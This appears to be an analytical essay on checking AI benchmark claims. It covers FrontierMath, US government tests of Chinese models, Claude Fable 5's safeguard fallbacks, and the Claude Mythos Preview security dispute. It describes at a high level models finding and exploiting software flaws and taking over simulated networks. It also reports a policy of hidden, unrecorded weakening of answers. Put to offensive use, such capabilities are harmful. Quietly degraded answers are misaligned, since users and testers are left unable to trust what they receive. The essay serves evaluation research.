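A benchmark score is harder to check than a proof, because the tester needs both the questions and the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI said that no model on the market had reached 2%. Epoch got access to o3 when OpenAI released it on April 16, 2025, four months after the announcement, and published its own result of about 10% two days later. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

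The 15-point gap is too large to be luck. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290, so the formula for comparing two runs gives the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, given the model more computing power, or benefited from the different set of problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

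The different problems can explain only part of the gap. In April, o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. Even if the newer version contained all 180 of the older problems and all 29 that o3 solved were among them, o3 would have solved only 16% of the older version, well short of 25%. The rest of the gap must come from the model or the way OpenAI ran it.

Both had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's. OpenAI probably reported the 25% score honestly, but it came from a system that customers couldn't buy.

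Epoch had a financial interest of its own. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had paid it to write 300 FrontierMath questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced its record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. A company that depends on OpenAI's money has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, so Epoch's low score is more believable than a high one would have been. Testing on the 50 hidden questions could show only roughly whether access had helped OpenAI, because at 10% accuracy a score on 50 questions has a margin of about ±8 points.

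### The US government's tests of Chinese models

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a government can test the models without the companies' help. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has done this since September 2025. Its first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software and security tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware noted that the tests left out V3.2, which DeepSeek had just released.

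CAISI has since become faster in some cases:

| Newest model tested | Released | Results published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 21, 2025 | Sep 30, 2025 | 40 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Jun 16, 2026 | Jul 17, 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 16, 2026 | Jul 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Aug 14, 2026 | Sep 17, 2026 | 34 |

A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese AI model release, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

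Kimi K3 is a good example of what a tester can learn in a week. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it before Moonshot released the weights, but could run only a few evaluations because of how the company hosted it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases K3's overall security rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 never reached the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average. That difference is large enough to be convincing even with 41 tasks, but K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, 32% to 24%, would be weak evidence on its own.

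CAISI's most disputed result concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models and close to the original GPT-5 in capability.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

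pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A computer then calculates which model abilities and task difficulties best fit all the results. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models that took different tests. CAISI reports ability on a scale like Chatbot Arena's, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points.

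CAISI took several precautions that most testers in these disputes have not taken. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 itself on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also included two tests that are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them.

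Even so, most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking challenges, on PortBench (translating programs into another programming language) and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, it scored between 5 points below and 5 points above. The first three carry half the total weight. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and the hacking challenges and the puzzles each make up a whole area, while PortBench makes up half of another.

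Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, found weaknesses in three of CAISI's benchmark results for V4. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. On an index that Epoch AI calculates from other benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since early 2025.

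Their broader objection is to CAISI's elicitation, because it ran the coding tasks in a simple harness with a fixed token budget, whereas companies train their models to work in products such as Claude Code. The same newsletter had criticised the first DeepSeek report for this in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, where Lambert and Brand (2025) wrote that CAISI's scores for knowledge and science questions were close to DeepSeek's, but that a weak harness had made its SWE-bench Verified scores much too low. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'.

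The harness probably doesn't fully explain V4's results. It should also have hurt V4 on SWE-bench Verified, where the model came within 5 points of Opus 4.6, and CAISI doesn't list ARC-AGI-2 among the tests that used it. The pattern also fits the suspicion that DeepSeek tuned its model to public benchmarks. Rerunning PortBench with each model in its preferred harness would help separate the two explanations, but only CAISI can do that, because it keeps the test secret to prevent cheating. The critics also disagree about how far open models trail closed ones. Brand thinks the best open models are close, and Lambert thinks they are further behind.

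CAISI isn't neutral. The institute has since changed its name, and its mandate now includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But not all of its findings favor American companies. It found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its estimate that GLM-5.2's hacking ability is about the same as Opus 4.6's matches UK AISI's finding on short security tasks. Because CAISI uses the same benchmarks for all the models, a change in the gap is more informative than any single estimate of its size.

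### Testing Claude Fable 5 through its safeguards

In the Kimi K3 study, CAISI and the British institute tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. Independent testers couldn't switch off the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Its classifiers blocked many requests about biology, chemistry and computer security, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 often answered them instead. A tester who didn't check which model had answered could end up with a score for a mixture of the two.

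Even finding out who had answered took work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded this in a separate log, not in the answer. Through the API, a blocked request simply came back as a refusal, and the tester could choose whether to send it on to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects the results that testers published before Anthropic withdrew the model:

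| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers counted | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 (1st place) | not reported |
| Vals Index | 75.14% (1st place) | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% (GPT-5.5: 24.0%) | 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone (GPT-5.5: 23.8%) |

Anthropic had said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found them in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Both figures may be right, because biology questions are less common in average customer use than in a benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests models for business use, reported refusals on nearly all biology and security questions.

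Neither GPQA score is a good measure of what Fable 5 knows. The 55.56% score counts refusals as wrong answers, and the 93.18% score includes answers from Opus 4.8. The 37.6-point difference is the share of all questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. If Opus 4.8 was right on 92% of the questions passed to it, Fable 5 refused about 41% of the test and got about 94% of the rest right. Even the 94% isn't comparable with other models' scores on the full test, because the questions Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

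Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, compared the models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus 4.8 taking over. On those tasks, Fable 5 did about as well as GPT-5.5 and much better than Opus 4.8, which scored 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The paper reports refusals on about 35% of tasks, but a composite score of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over in only about 15%, so the two figures probably measure different things.

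For most uses, the choice of scoring method hardly mattered. The Vals Index, which covers economically useful work, fell by only 0.22 points when Vals counted refusals as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* ranks the model first on every coding benchmark with a score. The scoring method still made a difference in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% with fallbacks to older models and 79.03% without them. The older models had helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, about 16 of them successfully.

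The ARC Prize Foundation didn't test Fable 5 on its private puzzles because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The puzzles are useful only while they stay secret, so the foundation refused to hand them over. It offered to publish results if Anthropic found a way to let it test without exposing the questions. Anthropic may have had a good reason for keeping the data, but its policy prevented one of the better independent tests of its model. A company could avoid this by exempting a few named evaluators from data retention.

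### The weakening that testers couldn't see

Unlike a refusal, Fable 5's hidden weakening of answers about AI development left no record. Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. Goldman reports that Anthropic had defended it as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Nathan Lambert, the newsletter writer who had criticised CAISI, called it "anti-science".

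Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but it could have affected almost every answer on a benchmark of AI research, which consists entirely of the requests the restriction was meant to catch. Vals AI runs such a benchmark, the RSI Index, which has five tasks that require a model to do AI research on its own. Fable 5.1 ranked first on it in September, with 35.03%. If Anthropic had kept the hidden weakening, nobody outside the company could have told whether a low score was due to a weak model or an active safeguard.

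A careful tester might still have become suspicious if Fable 5 had done worse than Opus 4.8 on AI research while beating it everywhere else, but that result wouldn't have shown what Fable 5 could do without the restriction. A restriction that lowered Fable 5 only to Opus 4.8's level would have been harder to notice.

### Scoring the model or the service

Testers of Fable 5 had to choose between measuring the model and measuring the service that customers get. The two are connected by

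service score = (1 − r) × m + r × f

where r is the share of tasks that the safeguards block, m is the model's success rate on the tasks it does itself, and f is the success rate of whatever happens to the blocked ones. If nothing else answers them, f is zero. On GPQA Diamond, r was about 0.41, m about 0.94 and f about 0.92 on the assumption made above.

Someone choosing a product needs the service score for their own kind of work. A programmer's r may be close to zero, but a biologist's was close to one in June 2026, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 was mostly getting Opus 4.8. If testers publish r, m and f separately for each subject, customers can calculate a score for their own mix of tasks. Testers should also date their figures, because r can change without any improvement in the model. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier of August 7 changed r a great deal, by the company's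 own measurement.

The service score can be badly misleading when testers are checking a claim that a model is dangerous. A low score on hacking tasks may mean only that the classifiers worked on the day of the test, and an attacker may later find a way around them. To learn what would happen then, testers need the model's score on all the tasks with the safeguards off. Even m isn't enough, because it covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through, which exclude most of the dangerous ones.

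*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the classifiers "describes a version of Claude Fable 5 the public can't reach". That is a good reason not to advertise the product with such a score, but people who decide whether to release or restrict a model still need one because they have to consider what happens if the safeguards fail. CAISI and the British institute had access without classifiers to the American models they compared with Kimi K3, while the private firms that tested Fable 5 had to use the version Anthropic sold to everyone.

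## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

On April 7, 2026, two months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave a group of companies and open-source developers access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first. Over the next nine weeks, security firms, a government institute, software maintainers and a research group published evidence on whether the model was that skilled. Many of their results seemed to contradict each other, mostly because the groups had tested different things.

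### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the model can find and then exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user tells it to. They call this "a substantial leap". The claim covers two skills. Discovery means finding a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Exploitation means writing a program, called an exploit, that uses the flaw.

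Anthropic directly compared how well Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit software flaws. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. These exploits worked against the engine alone, and Firefox has further layers of protection around it, but the increase is far too large to be luck.

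To show that Mythos Preview could find security flaws, the announcement relied mostly on examples. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 17-year-old one in a similar system called FreeBSD, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. People and automated tools had missed these flaws, but that doesn't show that an older AI model would have missed them, because nobody had given one the same search. Carlini and colleagues also report thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but they withheld the details of over 99% of their findings, which nobody had patched yet. Outsiders could therefore test other models only on a handful of published cases.

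The search was simple. Anthropic gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. Each copy of the model started from a different file, beginning with those Claude had ranked most likely to contain flaws. The model could run the program to test suspected flaws, and another copy reviewed the reports at the end. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

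Anthropic sells its models, and a claim that one is dangerously capable is also good advertising. The company may also have restricted access because it lacked capacity. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers.

Much of the public argument was about the model's ability to find flaws, but Anthropic was more worried about its ability to exploit them. Six weeks after the announcement, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into complete attacks.

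### AISLE's re-test and the repaired code

AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs security flaws, published a re-test within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes extracting the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, adding a note on where the function's data came from, and asking eight small or cheap models to assess its security. All eight reported the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Fort concluded that AI good enough to discover flaws was already "broadly accessible", and that the real advantage lies in the system built around a model, which is what AISLE sells.

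This test had no control. A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight, just as a program that always answers "prime" scored 100% on the first test in the GPT-4 dispute. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the eight models the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test". On April 9 he published results for seven of the models on both versions of the code:

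| Model | Reported a flaw in the original code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All runs | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

Across all runs, the models reported a flaw 100% of the time when there was one and 68% of the time when there wasn't. The likelihood ratio of a report is therefore 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5. For GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, the ratio is 1 on these runs, so their reports gave no information about whether the function was safe.

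Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A scanner with these error rates would report all 10, along with about 6,800 sound functions. An engineer would have to read about 680 reports for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate in practice is probably lower, because most code looks less like a flawed function than newly repaired code does.

A count of reports also leaves out the reasons the models gave. On the original code, they described the real error, and most correctly calculated how much space was left for the data. On the repaired code, they usually argued that a number could be negative, which is impossible in that program. An expert who reads the explanations can tell real errors from false reports, but that leaves much of the work to the expert.

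GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version. This is evidence that one cheap, openly available model can judge this function, though three runs can't rule out occasional false alarms. A model that raised them a quarter of the time would still have a 42% chance of raising none in three runs. GPT-OSS-120b was also the only one of eight models to work out the OpenBSD flaw completely, though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved. On a third task, it raised a false alarm about harmless code that resembles a well-known type of flaw, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b judged the code correctly.

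Fort had stated most of the limits himself. The models were given the relevant function and often a hint, they had no tools, and their results were an upper bound on how they would do in an unaided search. He also wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable. After the control, he argued that false alarms were why the system around the model mattered. That is a reasonable defence of AISLE's approach, but the control removed most of the support that the "eight out of eight" result had given his claim about small models. The Decoder also reported the control, in an article headlined with the claim that small open models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs".

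A search for unknown flaws has to succeed at several stages, so that roughly

chance of a useful find = chance of examining the right code × chance of recognising the flaw × chance that the report survives checking

In its first test, AISLE gave the models the function, which set the first factor to 1. It measured the second factor and left out the third. Anthropic's claim was about the product of all three factors. To test it, a tester has to start with the whole program, give no hints, allow each model the same budget, and count false alarms. The exploitation claim needs a separate test, in which each model gets the same known flaws and the tester checks whether its exploits run.

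### Searching whole files

On April 17, the code-scanning company Semgrep came closer to Anthropic's conditions. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes how Semgrep gave five models the entire file containing each of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model got eight attempts per file, and none of the 80 attempts produced a complete account of either flaw.

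Some attempts came close. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts and explained part of the mechanism. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after naming something else. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the function every time. When Semgrep gave the models only the function, both identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts. For these two models at least, finding the right place in the file was much harder than recognising the flaw there.

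Another company, Vidoc Security, got a much better result from Opus 4.6 on the same OpenBSD flaw. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, published in mid-April, the model first divided each file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD). A separate agent then examined each chunk and could look up anything else in the project. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, as well as one in the cryptography library Botan. Neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw or one in another cryptography library, wolfSSL.

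Opus 4.6 therefore failed in all eight attempts with Semgrep and succeeded in all three with Vidoc. If the two setups had been equally good, a split this complete would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely cause is the harness, although the two companies also judged success by slightly different rules. Semgrep's failures are good evidence that pasting a whole file into a prompt works poorly, but weak evidence that older models couldn't find these flaws. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31% per attempt even in Semgrep's setup, and Anthropic had made far more attempts, with a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

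Vidoc's result doesn't show that the older models match Mythos Preview either. Both companies chose the files in hindsight, and Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms its agents raised in the other chunks. Neither company ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions or tried to build an exploit. Vidoc also sells a product that manages this kind of work, so it benefits if people believe public models are good enough and the hard part is organising them.

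Semgrep argued that finding a known flaw after the fact proves little without a count of false alarms. In Semgrep's *Mythos*, a commentary on the dispute, the company judged that the model's biggest advance was in building exploits. It later tested how well models find access-control flaws that expose one user's records to another. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, the model came 15th out of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found. But the comparison was uneven, because an AI judge scored Mythos while an automatic matching rule scored the others, and Mythos was running in a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once. Even the same result from a fair test would not have contradicted Anthropic's main examples, which were errors in how programs handle memory.

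### Two versions under one name

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first results within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, a level that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

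These simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI wrote that it therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* presented this as a finding that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested any hardened networks.

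At the end of April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes. Sceptics took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was nothing special, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a disaster. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from before the launch. On May 13, five weeks after the announcement, it published results for a newer one:

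| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" since its launch. According to Epoch AI, however, Glasswing members had been using the newer version since April 7. The dispute over GPT-5.5 had involved comparing a product on sale with a preliminary version of a model that hardly anyone could use.

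Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the tie between GPT-5.5 and the early version was weak evidence that they were equally good. The improvement from three to six could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would come out at least that far ahead almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower results also suggest that the newer version is better, but benchmarks with many more tasks provide better evidence that the versions differ.

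The models solved so many of AISI's shorter exercises that the results could not distinguish between them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

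### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the developers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, used Mythos Preview to search for unknown flaws in their own code. These searches were a much closer test of Anthropic's claim about discovering flaws than re-testing published examples, and the developers could judge the reports better than anyone else. Mozilla was delighted with the results, but curl's lead developer was not.

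Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, had signed up for access to the model but never got it. Someone else used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for him, and he received the report on May 6. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools.

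Mythos had fewer bugs left to find because AI scanners from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools could find the easy bugs before others did, and that curl was only one project.

Mozilla had announced its results on April 21. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying it used "an early version" of the model, after an earlier collaboration with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The early version may have tied with GPT-5.5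 at attacking networks, but it could evidently find many bugs.

Mozilla changed much more than the model between the 22 and the 271, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between the two models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that after the first collaboration its engineers built their own harness, ran it on many machines in parallel, and connected it to their system for tracking and fixing bugs. More than 100 people contributed code. Firefox got 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla credits both better models and dramatically better ways of using them.

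The 423 fixes break down as follows:

- 271 were the announced Mythos Preview findings in Firefox 150.
- 41 came from outside reports.
- 111 came from Mozilla's other internal work. Roughly a third of these were further Mythos Preview findings, a third came from other models in the same harness, and a third from older methods.

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 fixes and the other models for about 37. That would be a strong result if Mozilla had given the models equal time on comparable code, but it doesn't report how it divided the work. Mozilla says swapping models in its harness is "trivial", so it could have run Opus 4.6 with the same budget on the same Firefox files from before the fixes. Readers would have learned far more about Mythos Preview from that comparison than from the total of 271.

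The contrast between curl and Firefox has several likely causes. A browser is a far larger program than curl and gives attackers far more ways in. Mozilla's harness confirms suspected flaws by writing and running a test, while the curl report describes checking each candidate by rereading the source code. Reading alone is more likely to let through false positives, such as behaviour that the documentation already explains. The two teams also rate severity differently. Mozilla rates certain memory errors as high severity without checking whether anyone could exploit them, and says that one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. None of its 271 findings shows how well the model can exploit flaws.

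Anthropic's own severity figures look better than curl's. Carlini and colleagues had experts check 198 reports, and the experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. But Anthropic hired those experts and sent them only the findings it rated most severe. A program's maintainers also know which odd behaviour is deliberate, which outside experts may not.

Curl had many more flaws in May than the single finding might have suggested. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced 22 more vulnerabilities for the October 14 release, one of them serious enough for the team to bring the release forward. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. That month, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project at once, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. His team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed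 36 of the others as ordinary bugs. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses.

Some of the later vulnerabilities may be in code written after the May scan, and newer tools found many of them. But curl's developers work out when each flaw entered the code, so anyone could count how many of the later ones were already in the version that Mythos Preview scanned. That count would give a rough estimate of how much the scan missed. It would strengthen Stenberg's sceptical conclusion and weaken the usual excuse that there was nothing left to find.

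### Epoch AI's synthesis

On June 11, nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treats exploitation and discovery as separate questions and reaches a confident answer only on exploitation.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. A model's lead over that trend is

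months ahead = (model's score − trend's score on its release date) / trend's rise per month

The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between the two models. Epoch still judges Mythos Preview much better at building exploits, because new benchmarks that neither model has saturated show big differences. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 real vulnerabilities, a much larger sample than the ten attempts per network in AISI's simulations.

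This estimate is not entirely independent of Anthropic, because much of the lead comes from four sources, one of which is a benchmark that Anthropic built and ran itself. The other three are ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks. If Epoch has an interest of its own, it would favor OpenAI, which had paid Epoch to write mathematics questions, but Epoch ranked OpenAI's model second.

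According to Epoch, people who thought the two models were equal had relied on either the early version or nearly saturated benchmarks. Neither group had made measurement errors.

For discovery, Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. Those rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like a large effect of the new model, but roughly

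vulnerabilities found = money spent on searching × vulnerabilities found per dollar

and Project Glasswing had just offered up to $100 million in credits. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline. If the organisations had also spent 3.6 times as much on searching, they could have found that many without any improvement in the model. The published counts don't include spending, so Epoch left open how much better Mythos Preview is at discovery on a fixed budget. It thinks the model's advantage there lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The curl scan supports this only in part, since the model's ordinary bug reports were accurate but four of its five vulnerabilities were not.

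The quickest results answered the narrowest questions:

| Evidence | Published in 2026 | Weeks after the announcement | What set it apart from the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | by Apr 9 | less than 1 | Models got the flawed function, and often a hint |
| AISI, first test | by Apr 14 | 1 | Early version, networks without defenders |
| Semgrep | Apr 17 | 1½ | Whole files, one simple prompt, no Mythos Preview |
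| Mozilla | Apr 21 | 2 | Unknown flaws, large harness and staff |
| The Decoder, on GPT-5.5 | Apr 30 | 3 | Compared GPT-5.5 with the early version |
| Stenberg | May 11 | 5 | Unknown flaws, one scan of heavily searched code |
| AISI, second test | May 13 | 5 | April version |
| Epoch AI | Jun 11 | 9 | New benchmarks that the models had not saturated |

Some of this delay was avoidable. Anthropic knew from the start that AISI had tested an early version, and labeling the first results that way would have prevented much of the argument about GPT-5.5. But other people needed time to build the unsaturated benchmarks.

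Anthropic's announcement included one comparison close to the kind needed to answer the discovery question. The company ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also caused ten crashes at level 5, where the attacker controls what the program does, while Opus 4.6 caused none.

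With the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, an improvement but a much smaller one than the rise from 2 exploits to 181. The runs probably didn't cost the same, however. Fort puts the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so the older model may have found more crashes per dollar. Running Opus 4.6 several times on each entry point would show whether the extra runs find new crashes or mostly repeat earlier ones.

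## Controlled trials with people

Some disputed claims are about what people can do with a model, and testing the model alone can't settle them. A coding agent may pass a benchmark and still slow down a programmer who has to check its work. A chatbot may answer virology questions better than virologists and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Claims about how much a model helps its users are claims about uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the popular term "uplift study" because that label doesn't specify how the researchers made the comparison or what they measured.

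In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. People who choose to use AI may be keener or have easier work than people who don't, and random assignment evens out such differences on average. The comparison group keeps the tools that people would otherwise use, such as a search engine, so the trial measures the model's benefit over those tools. Researchers also name their main outcome in advance, because checking many outcomes makes it likely that at least one will appear to show an effect by chance.

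### Developers who thought they were faster

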